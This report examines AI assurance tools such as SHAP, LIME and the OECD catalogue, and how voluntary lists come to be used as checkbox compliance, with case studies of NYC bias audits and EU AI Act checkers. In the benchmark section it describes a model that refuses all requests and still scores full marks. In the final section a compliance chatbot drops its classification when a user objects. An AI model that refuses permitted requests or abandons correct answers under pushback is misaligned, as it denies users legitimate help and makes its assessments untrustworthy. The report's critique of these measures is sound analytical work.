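The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's expected prediction given only the values of the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction when feature i's value is added to those in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

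The formula is mathematically sound, but v(S) is a difficulty. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the program has to fill in values for the features being treated as unknown. The two standard ways to do this can give different answers.

In a simple example, a model has two features. Feature 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and feature 2 is always a copy of it. The model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Its average prediction is 0.5. For a person whose features are both 1, it predicts 1, so there is a difference of 0.5 to share out.

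The first method fills in a missing feature with values drawn at random from the whole dataset. When only feature 2 is known, the expected prediction is therefore 0.5, so feature 2 has added nothing. The second method fills in a missing feature with values that fit the known features. Since feature 2 is a copy of feature 1, knowing it reveals feature 1, and the expected prediction rises to 1.

| What the program knows | Expected prediction, first method | Expected prediction, second method |
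|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for features 1 and 2** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** |

Two features can be added in only two orders, so each feature's credit is the average of two numbers. Under the second method, whichever feature is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.25.

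Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Suppose feature 1 is the district where a loan applicant lives and feature 2 is the applicant's ethnicity, in a town so segregated that one reveals the other. The first method gives ethnicity no credit because the model never uses that column. The second gives it half the credit because it carries the same information as the district. A bank that wanted to look fair would prefer the first result, while an investigator looking for indirect discrimination would learn more from the second. If the bank reports only that "the SHAP value for ethnicity is zero", its customers can't tell whether to be reassured.

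The credit a feature receives also depends on which other features are included. Kaye notes that the person running the analysis decides which features count as players and which are redundant. If that person deleted the copy and ran the second method again, the credit for feature 1 would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, although the model's predictions would not change.

An exact copy is an extreme case, but features in real data often overlap, as income does with education and postcode. An expert who knows which method the software uses can allow for this, but many users lack that knowledge. Kaye describes a survey of data scientists who worked with SHAP-based tools. Many could not accurately say what the values represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular, even though they didn't understand them. A place in an official catalogue could plausibly strengthen this kind of trust,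 though the survey did not look at catalogues.

### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in 2016, explains a single decision by experiment. It creates many slightly altered versions of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. If the formula gives income a large coefficient, LIME reports that income was important for this decision. The hope is that even a complicated model behaves simply across sufficiently similar cases, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight.

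The program generates the altered versions at random, so its explanation can change from one run to the next. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least £30,000, and an applicant who earns £40,000 wants to know why she was approved. The program draws 20 imaginary applicants at random with incomes between £29,000 and £51,000. Only one in 22 of the incomes in that range falls below the cutoff, so in about 39% of runs the model will approve all 20 applicants, and the program will report that income made no difference. In the other 61%, it will report that income mattered.

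Programs normally draw many more than 20 cases, which makes this kind of accident much rarer. Kaye writes that a second run on the same case will produce a different explanation, but with enough samples the difference may be too small to matter.

Drawing more samples does not determine how large the neighbourhood should be. If the program only samples incomes within £5,000 of the applicant's, the model will accept every imaginary applicant, and income will seem irrelevant however many cases the program draws. If it samples incomes within £20,000, the model will refuse a quarter of the imaginary applicants and income will seem important. Someone has to choose the range, and the applicant usually won't know which one they chose.

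### What explanations are good for

SHAP and LIME work with almost any kind of model, which is a large part of their appeal, and both are useful for finding faults. Suppose one of them attributes most of a hospital model's pneumonia prediction to the part of an X-ray that shows which machine took it. Even if the attribution is inexact, the developer has an excellent reason to investigate, and can test the suspicion directly by covering up that part of the image. Used like this, the methods generate hypotheses, and a misleading explanation wastes an afternoon of the developer's time.

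They are much weaker as evidence that a finished system is acceptable. Each explanation usually covers a single decision, so a dozen sensible ones don't show that the model is sensible in general. A rejected applicant also can't learn from them what to change, because a high value for income doesn't show whether another £1,000 would have been enough. For high-stakes decisions, some of the researchers Kaye cites would avoid the problem where possible by using models simple enough to read directly.

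People can also manipulate explanations. The company that provides an explanation often has an interest in how it looks, and Kaye cites research on this conflict as well as findings that explanations of deep learning models can be fragile. Even without outright deception, a company can try several defensible versions of a method and publish the one that makes its model look best. A company's explanation of its own model is therefore weaker evidence than one from an independent examiner who has access to the model.

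Kaye's literature search ended in October 2023, but the criticism has continued. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) names the four-fifths rule, LIME and SHAP as examples of very concrete tools, and describes concerns that such tools have a narrow focus and may not achieve the ethical principles behind them. Better software can reduce LIME's random variation and make SHAP faster, but it cannot remove the disagreement in the two-feature example, which comes from an ambiguity in the question.

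### Do the tools change anything?

A tool can use sound mathematics and still achieve nothing, because developers ignore it or because the harm arises somewhere else. It therefore matters whether anyone has checked what happens when people use these tools. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss such evaluations. It found that most of the evaluations concentrated on usability, with much less attention to whether the tools changed the systems developers built.

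Kuehnert and colleagues searched more widely. They collected 226 tools for responsible AI from the research literature and looked in each one's documentation for any sign that its creators had checked its usability or effectiveness. They found some in 82 cases, or 36.3%. (They give the number without any as 151, which would bring the total to 233. The percentage they report alongside it, 63.7%, matches 144.)

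The standard for those 82 was low, since a hypothetical case study or a test of whether the code ran properly was enough. Model Cards, a well-known template for describing what a model is for and how well it performs, qualified with two hypothetical examples. Later research found that the template's emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms, which might have mattered more to the communities affected. However, the researchers only counted checks that a tool's own documentation mentioned, so they will have missed some that others carried out later. They suspect busy organisations would miss those later checks too.

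Some of the tools that one review lists as validated, including Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, are also on the World Privacy Forum's list of problems. The same review recommends the Government Accountability Office's framework as one of the few validated tools that cover an AI system's whole life, from the first proposal to monitoring after launch, but that framework is also one of the seven tools that Kaye counted. The two reviews don't really contradict each other, because the first checked for any evidence that someone had tried a tool, while the World Privacy Forum's checked whether the tool referred to a criticised method. A buyer who read only one of them would get the wrong impression, and neither review shows whether a tool prevents harm.

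AI Fairness 360 can adjust training data, modify a model and test the result, but a model that passed every fairness test could still be part of an unfair service. Kuehnert and colleagues point to a study of a hotline for reporting child abuse, where staff saw a model's output and then decided which calls to investigate. Different workers made different decisions from the same output, and senior staff were more likely to send a case for investigation.

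Neither study sampled the OECD catalogue. Kuehnert and colleagues took their tools from academic papers and excluded those they considered too narrow, such as a single method for explaining models. Commercial products, which make up many of the OECD's recent additions, may be better or worse. They are probably not much better, since the OECD doesn't ask for evidence of effectiveness and vendors have little reason to pay for a study that might embarrass them.

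### Do metrics measure what they are named after?

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is said to measure. For example, a bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of health, however precise it is. Kaye recommends that people who assess governance tools first write down what a metric calculates, then ask whether that is what the policy is meant to achieve.

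Sometimes a metric fails because its results are unstable. Kaye cites an audit of two commercial systems that predicted job applicants' personalities. The auditors concluded that the results were too unstable for the systems to count as valid tests. If, hypothetically, a system rated the same applicant outgoing in one file format and shy in another, the company's definition of "outgoing" would hardly matter.

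Fairness metrics have probably had the most scrutiny. McCormack (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 63 publications against the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI and found that fairness had the most developed measures. For the other six, which include transparency, accountability and human oversight, the survey could often offer only starting points. Researchers have found many faults in fairness metrics such as the four-fifths rule partly because they have studied them closely. A method listed as measuring accountability may have no published criticism simply because nobody has studied it.

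Language models have made the problem more pressing, because developers now test them for broad qualities such as safety and reasoning, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A harmlessness benchmark, for example, might consist of 500 dangerous requests and score a model by how many it refuses. A model that refused all requests, even harmless ones, would get full marks. The score would count refusals accurately, but a developer who called it "harmlessness" would be misleading people.

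For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the property they wanted to measure, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and concluded that these weaknesses undermined the claims researchers made from the results. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that scores 82% has answered only four more questions correctly than one that scores 80%, and luck could easily explain the difference.

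These were benchmarks that had already passed peer review at competitive conferences, which the OECD does not require of the metrics it lists.

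## How does a voluntary list become something people must comply with?

Developers are free to ignore a voluntary catalogue, but other people can take that freedom away even if the publisher never changes the list's status. Customers may start to routinely ask for it, a regulator may order companies to follow it, and legislators and judges can favour companies that have done so. Cybersecurity and employment law have examples of all of these, and AI law is starting to produce its own.

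### Habit

The OWASP Top 10 lists the most serious security risks for web applications, such as online shops and banking sites. OWASP describes it as primarily an awareness document but admits that organisations have used it as a de facto standard since the first edition in 2003. OWASP can't require anyone to use the list, so it became a standard through habit. Customers who want a secure website need something to ask for, and ten items from a respected nonprofit are easy to write into a contract. The admission is credible because OWASP would prefer people to use a different document as their standard, but OWASP gives no figures for how many contracts or audits depend on the list.

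OWASP is partly responsible for the confusion. On its project page, OWASP calls the list both "the reference standard" for web security risks and a "standard awareness document", and urges companies to adopt it. A manager who reads this could reasonably conclude that the list is something to comply with.

The list makes a poor test because it names broad kinds of risk, while a tester needs something specific to check. One of the ten risks is insecure design. Suppose a bank's website lets customers reset a forgotten password by entering their date of birth. A scanner that looks for programming mistakes will find none, because the program does what its designers intended, but anyone who knows a customer's date of birth can get into the account.

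Another of the risks is failing to record suspicious activity and respond to it. OWASP explains that a scanner can detect when a program keeps no records at all. An auditor has to interview staff and look at how they handled real incidents to learn whether the records are useful. Attacking the site won't show this either, because testers usually work on a separate copy that the company rarely monitors as closely as the real one.

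According to *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* (Underhill, 2025), OWASP released a draft of the current edition of its Top 10 in November 2025. *OWASP Top 10 2025*, by the security firm NVISO, reviews the new list from the perspective of a penetration tester, who is paid to attack a company's application. The tester can use the application but usually can't see its source code or log in to its servers.

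| Risk in the 2025 edition | What an outside tester can find |
|---|---|
| Broken access control | Most problems, if someone explains who should have access to what |
| Security misconfiguration | Visible mistakes such as open ports, but not how the company stores its passwords and keys |
| Software supply chain failures | Outdated components, but not weaknesses in how the company builds its software |
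| Cryptographic failures | Badly encrypted connections, but probably not badly stored data |
| Injection | Many problems |
| Insecure design | Some of the consequences, but often not the cause, and too late to prevent it |
| Authentication failures | Most problems |
| Software or data integrity failures | Mainly one flaw, in how a program unpacks data it receives |
| Logging and alerting failures | Usually nothing |
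| Mishandling of exceptional conditions | Some problems, often by accident |

A customer who pays for a test "according to the Top 10" and gets a clean report can't conclude that the site is free of the ten risks. NVISO thinks customers shouldn't ask for such a test and security firms shouldn't offer one.

OWASP's list used to be more suitable as a checklist. OWASP originally presented it as a set of vulnerabilities that needed immediate repair and told security professionals to include them in their reviews. Since then, it has added 12 categories and removed only 7, merging others to keep the total at ten. Half of the categories now cover more than 30 types of weakness each. Early users who treated the list as a checklist were doing roughly what OWASP had asked, and the habit continued after OWASP changed the document.

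For testing, OWASP now recommends its Application Security Verification Standard, which it designed for that purpose. It also discourages vendors from claiming that their tools cover the whole Top 10, "because it's simply untrue".

This advice has not ended the habit. UltraViolet Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 2025 and What It Means for Modern AppSec Programs* says secure design and supply chain integrity are now "effectively required" because so many organisations follow the list. UltraViolet Cyber is a security company, so it benefits if customers feel obliged to act. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) is a 52-page document that links each of the ten risks to controls in a much larger framework. It helps an organisation see which of its existing controls bear on a risk, but it also makes it easy to mark insecure design as covered because the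 matching controls are ticked.

### Orders from a regulator

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary body after a blackout in the northeastern United States in 1965. In 2003 a much larger blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress passed a law that let NERC develop enforceable standards. Its cybersecurity standards became mandatory in 2008, according to *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* by Sahin, Sahin and colleagues. There are now 14 standards, covering areas such as staff training, software updates and physical protection, and regional bodies can penalise power companies that don't comply.

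When Congress made a voluntary list compulsory, it also set up a process for writing the rules, in which NERC proposes standards and a federal commission reviews them, approves them and sometimes orders changes. A government that made AI assurance compulsory in this way would probably set up a similar process, and many of the weaker methods in today's catalogues might not pass the review.

The US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, by contrast, was mandatory for some organisations from the start. It lists software and hardware flaws that attackers are already using. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, created the catalogue in the same directive that required federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. It only recommended the catalogue to companies and to state and local governments. CISA argued that organisations needed a short list because they could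 not fix all of the more than 18,000 vulnerabilities identified in 2020 at once. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the agencies had to report their progress, but at first CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadlines.

In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive, which, as ExecutiveGov reported, revoked the one from 2021. Agencies must now consider four factors when deciding how quickly to fix a flaw:

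- whether outsiders can reach the affected system
- whether the flaw is in the catalogue
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attacker would gain

The agency has three days to deal with a flaw that is serious on all four counts, and must also check whether someone has already used it to break in.

The directive affects some companies through their contracts with agencies, although it does not apply to companies directly. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run or support agency systems. The firm expected the rules to appear in future contracts, and perhaps in the requirements of FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

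On 16 June FedRAMP (2026) announced that every certified cloud service would have to follow its new vulnerability rules from 7 December 2026. Under these rules, a provider must fix flaws listed in CISA's vulnerability catalogue by the agency's deadlines unless it has a valid technical reason not to. FedRAMP had originally planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It now intends to revoke the certification of any service that still isn't following them after 7 March 2027.

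A company that wants to sell cloud services to the US government has to treat CISA's list as binding, though no law forces it to seek that business. The law firm also warned that people might mistake the directive for a patching schedule for all organisations. If enough customers and insurers made that mistake, companies that have no dealings with the government would in practice have to follow the schedule too.

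### Legal rewards

Legislators can also leave a list voluntary and reward the companies that follow it. They can do this through a safe harbour, a legal rule that gives an organisation a defence or a presumption in its favour if it followed a named framework.

Ohio created a legal safe harbour for cybersecurity in August 2018. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* explains that the state wanted to give organisations a legal incentive to write and carry out security programmes. Suppose hackers steal 40,000 customers' records from an Ohio retailer, and the customers sue for negligence. Normally, the two sides would argue about what security a reasonable retailer would have had. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the retailer has an affirmative defence if it can show that it had a suitable written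 security programme, complied with it, and based it on a recognised framework. This defence can defeat the claim even if the customers prove everything they allege.

The law names the frameworks, which include NIST's cybersecurity framework, FedRAMP's security assessment framework and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. A company that relies on the payment card industry's standard must also follow one of the others. How much security a company needs depends on its size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and a few similar factors, so a village dentist doesn't need as much security as a bank.

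Legislators anticipated some of the dangers of a checklist. A written policy alone doesn't qualify, because the company must "create, maintain, and comply with" its programme. When the publisher of a framework revises it, companies have a year to comply with the new version. This may bring in CISA's catalogue, because an Ohio company that chose FedRAMP as its framework might have to follow the new deadlines too if a court treated FedRAMP's 2026 rules as a revision of the framework named in the law.

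The protection does not cover claims for breach of contract or violations of other statutes, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*. The company also has to prove that it conformed, which may be hard because many of the frameworks are general and few have a formal certification process. A cautious company would probably keep as many documents as possible, including some that exist mainly to show a judge rather than to record real security work.

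State legislators have since applied the idea to AI. They mostly name the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, or documents related to it.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026 (Chambers, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026). It bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and sets penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix. However, a company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including adversarial testing or a complaint from a user. An internal review counts only if the company also substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or with "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

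Following the NIST profile is therefore not a defence by itself in Texas, and a company that tests its systems can do without the profile. The incentive to adopt it is fairly weak and may not last. Chambers considers the future of the Texas law uncertain because the Trump administration wants to avoid different AI rules in each state.

Colorado planned a stronger rule and then abandoned it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to have a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that had found and fixed its violation would also have had an affirmative defence if it otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and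 the ISO standard, or with an equivalent framework.

None of this ever applied, because on 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, the governor signed a law to replace it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) attributes the change to complaints that the act was too complex and burdensome, and to a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The new law drops the risk management programme but requires companies to tell consumers when AI materially influences an important decision about them, and to explain decisions that go against them. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) adds that legislators replaced the affirmative defence with a 60-day period in which companies can correct violations. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though when the governor signed it, xAI's lawsuit could still have delayed it.

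A framework can gain legal backing and later lose it. But companies had two years to prepare for the original Colorado act, and any that adopted the NIST framework in that time probably kept it, since customers and other states may ask for it.

The European Union offers the largest reward for following a standard. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, if a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption of conformity applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

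Companies can ignore a harmonised standard and show compliance in another way. For certain biometric systems, however, a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards can usually assess its own system, while one that hasn't must go to an outside body, which is more expensive. Most companies will therefore probably follow a standard if it exists. This is reasonable if the standard is good, but if it contains a weak test, the presumption of conformity will protect companies that pass the test until someone changes or challenges the standard.

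### Courts that defer to compliance structures

Judges can give a list legal weight even if no legislator has named it. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happened in employment law, most fully in *Working Law* (2016).

In 1964 Congress banned employment discrimination but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaints procedures in response. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another until they were normal in large companies, although few people had checked whether they reduced discrimination. When employees sued, employers pointed to the structures as evidence of good faith.

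Edelman and her colleagues examined federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned an organisation's compliance structure, judges who treated it as relevant, and judges who deferred to it by accepting its existence as evidence of compliance without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates help determine what the law means.

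In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer can sometimes defend itself against a claim of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. Employers had first adopted complaints procedures voluntarily, but after the ruling an employer without one was in a much weaker legal position.

Judges have some reason to rely on complaints procedures. They can't investigate every workplace, and a procedure that employees trust is decent evidence that an employer takes discrimination seriously. But relying on a procedure is a problem when the judge doesn't ask whether anyone uses it or what happens to those who do.

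A judge in a case about AI could easily be in the same position. Suppose a rejected applicant sues a lender, and the lender shows that it tested its model with a fairness tool from an official catalogue and got a ratio of 0.85. To see why that might prove very little, the judge would have to know that the four-fifths rule comes from US hiring and ignores sample size. A lawyer with a good expert witness could explain this, but many applicants can't afford one. This is an inference from Edelman's evidence, which covers only American employment law. Judges may scrutinize AI tools more closely because the tools are new and judges aren't used to trusting them.

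### Marketing

Vendors can make a list seem more authoritative than its publisher intends. In a March 2024 press release, Holistic AI (2024) announced that the OECD had "included" its products in the catalogue, and described the catalogue as a source of "robust solutions". "Included" is accurate, but the company's website announcement used the words "accepted" and "approved", which suggest that the products passed a test.

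The problem is more serious for one listed product, Holistic AI's audits for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. The OECD has no role in enforcing the law, and the listing offers no legal protection. But an employer shopping for a legally required audit could read that an international organisation had approved this one and naturally assume that it satisfies the city.

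It is unclear how many other vendors describe their listings this way. The OECD has little control over the wording. Its disclaimer is on its own website, and a buyer may see only the vendor's website.

It is also unclear whether anyone has tested how readers understand the OECD's disclaimer. The closest research concerns dietary supplements, whose American manufacturers must accompany certain health claims with a notice that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated them. A 2015 research review by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that these notices do not reliably communicate their intended message. Professional buyers of AI software are presumably more careful than shoppers in a pharmacy, but they also have more reason to want an official name in their files.

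### Where the OECD catalogue stands

Marketing is the only one of these routes on which the OECD catalogue has clearly moved.

The catalogue is unlikely to become a standard through habit, as the OWASP Top 10 did, because it lists more than 900 tools and nobody can comply with them all, whereas the OWASP list has ten risks that fit on a slide. People are more likely to get into the habit of asking whether a particular tool is listed. Even the UK government, which calls the catalogue a "one-stop-shop", is recommending that people browse it rather than follow it.

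A regulator could hardly order companies to use the whole OECD catalogue, because few of its entries imply a definite action. By contrast, each entry in CISA's catalogue is a specific flaw that attackers are known to exploit, and an agency that has the affected software knows roughly what to do about it. A regulator could more easily require one tool from the OECD catalogue.

Chile's bidding terms for public-sector AI are a partial example, since they mention LIME, a tool the OECD also lists. But LIME was famous long before the OECD listed it, so the Chilean government didn't need the catalogue to find it. There is no well-known example of a procurement rule, tender or company report that depends on a tool being listed. One may well exist unnoticed, because governments publish tenders on many websites and most companies don't explain how they chose their tests.

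The catalogue does not provide a safe harbour either. It is not among the frameworks that Ohio's legislators named, and the defences in the Texas law and the abandoned Colorado act don't mention it. In the EU, only a reference in the Official Journal creates the presumption of conformity. Some of the technical standards in the catalogue could become harmonised standards, but their legal force would not come from the OECD.

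The Texas law lets a company that relies on an internal review use any "nationally or internationally recognized" framework for managing AI risks. Suppose a company has followed an obscure framework that a consultancy wrote and submitted to the OECD. The law's wording leaves room for the company's lawyer to argue that a listing by an organisation of 38 countries makes the framework internationally recognised. The attorney general would point to the OECD's disclaimer and would probably win.

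## Are AI assurance tools already used to tick boxes?

The best evidence comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 made a fairness metric mandatory for employers. Many of the bias audits employers have published seem to meet the law's requirements but give little evidence of whether their hiring is fair. Evidence from elsewhere is weaker, mainly because researchers have studied the tools more than the people who use them.

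### What New York employers must publish

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers can't use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool selects applicants, the four-fifths rule compares this same ratio with 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, although a rejected applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

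If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, women are only a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the required metrics for failing to represent how employers use these tools.

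### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than the interview would need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that the law doesn't apply to employers as long as human managers play the predominant role. Outsiders have no practical way to check how much weight a manager gave a score.

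This makes a missing audit hard to interpret. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had published an audit.

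The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and others may have posted their audits where nobody would look. The researchers call this null compliance, because nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

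### Which audits employers publish

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in that study's audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also learned that an employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but they never found out why. The employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

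Employers have an obvious reason to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Publishing only good audits is a form of gaming, because it makes the published ratios look better without making any tool fairer. The auditors' accounts are decent evidence that some employers do this, but not of how common it is, since nobody can compare the published audits with the withheld ones.

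Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to, because one report can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to count. But the 53% shows that many employers publish unflattering results, so selective publication can't be the only explanation.

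### How auditors produce the numbers

The audits themselves provide stronger evidence of checkbox compliance. Gerchick and colleagues found several ways an audit could contain all the expected tables and still reveal almost nothing about the employer.

- **Invented applicants.** Auditors may use test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so an audit like this would probably find little bias however biased the real tool was.
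- **Other companies' applicants.** An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring, and readers often couldn't tell whether it had.
- **Missing applicants.** In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, there were far more unknown applicants than known ones.

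Applicants whose race or sex was unknown could change many of the results. The researchers found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if, for each ratio, all of these applicants belonged to the group being measured, though they consider that assumption unrealistic. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

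Some auditors also seem to have misunderstood the calculation. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most successful one.

Only a small part of this appears to have broken the city's rules. An employer that posts an audit of random numbers may have done everything the law requires, which is close to a textbook case of checkbox compliance. One auditor recorded that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

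Holistic AI, which has listed its Local Law 144 audits in the OECD catalogue, was one of the two most common auditors in the collection, with 20% of the reports. Wright and colleagues note that its audit for the company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. There may have been a good reason, such as too little data, and nobody has shown that any employer chose Holistic AI because of the listing. But the case shows that an accurate catalogue entry for "bias audits" reveals little about the audits customers receive.

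### Weak enforcement

The city did little to discourage empty audits. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and tied with Holistic AI as the most common auditor. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies' compliance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

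The city department found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, adds that the department received only two complaints in two years. Most applicants would have no way of knowing that a tool had scored them, let alone that the law covered it, so the low number of complaints doesn't mean they were satisfied. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may have improved since.

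New York's experience is good evidence of what can happen when a government requires a metric but sets no standard for the result and rarely checks the data. It is weaker evidence about voluntary catalogues, because their users have no fine to avoid and can stop using them at any time.

### Checking compliance with a questionnaire

Companies can use online compliance checkers to find out what the EU AI Act requires of them. These typically consist of a questionnaire followed by an automatic report. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 checkers and studied 12 that were popular, open to anyone and based on the final text of the law. Of the 12, eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse documents or test results. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

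The researchers invented six cases, ranging from an email spam filter to software that reads workers' emotions. They put each case through the eight questionnaires, which gave them 48 reports. They also looked at which of 18 AI Act articles each of the 12 checkers covered.

| Subject in the AI Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | 10 |
| Whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
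| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 9 |
| Quality of training data | 5 |
| Human oversight | 5 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Effects on fundamental rights | 3 |

The checkers are much better at sorting systems into categories than at assessing them, because a few questions can establish that a program ranks job applicants, while judging its training data requires someone to look at the data. A company that sells CV-screening software could learn in ten minutes that its product is high-risk, but it would still have most of its work to do. A manager who mistook the checker's report for a finished assessment might file it and do nothing more.

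Tao and colleagues did not calculate how often the checkers gave the same answer or how often they were wrong. They chose not to set a correct legal answer for every output, since the answer can depend on details of the case. They do describe some clear mistakes. For example, the TÜV Risk Navigator treats any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban applies to law enforcement in public places. A company with a permitted private system can continue only by answering, inaccurately, that it does none of the things on the tool's list.

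The chatbots' answers were less stable. When running on GPT-4o, EU AI Act Insight, a customised version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified one system as prohibited, but with GPT-5 it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right that time, but users might also get the answer they want by objecting to a correct one.

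None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A company could therefore adjust its answers until it got a lower risk category, then keep the report to show its customers. The researchers warn of this but did not observe anyone doing it.

Many of the reports were also vague. On average, about 65% of their sentences contained a hedging word or phrase, such as "may". For the European Commission's own checker, the figure was 83%. Some caution is appropriate, because a checker can't know every relevant fact. But the reports often didn't identify which missing fact caused the doubt, so a user couldn't resolve it.

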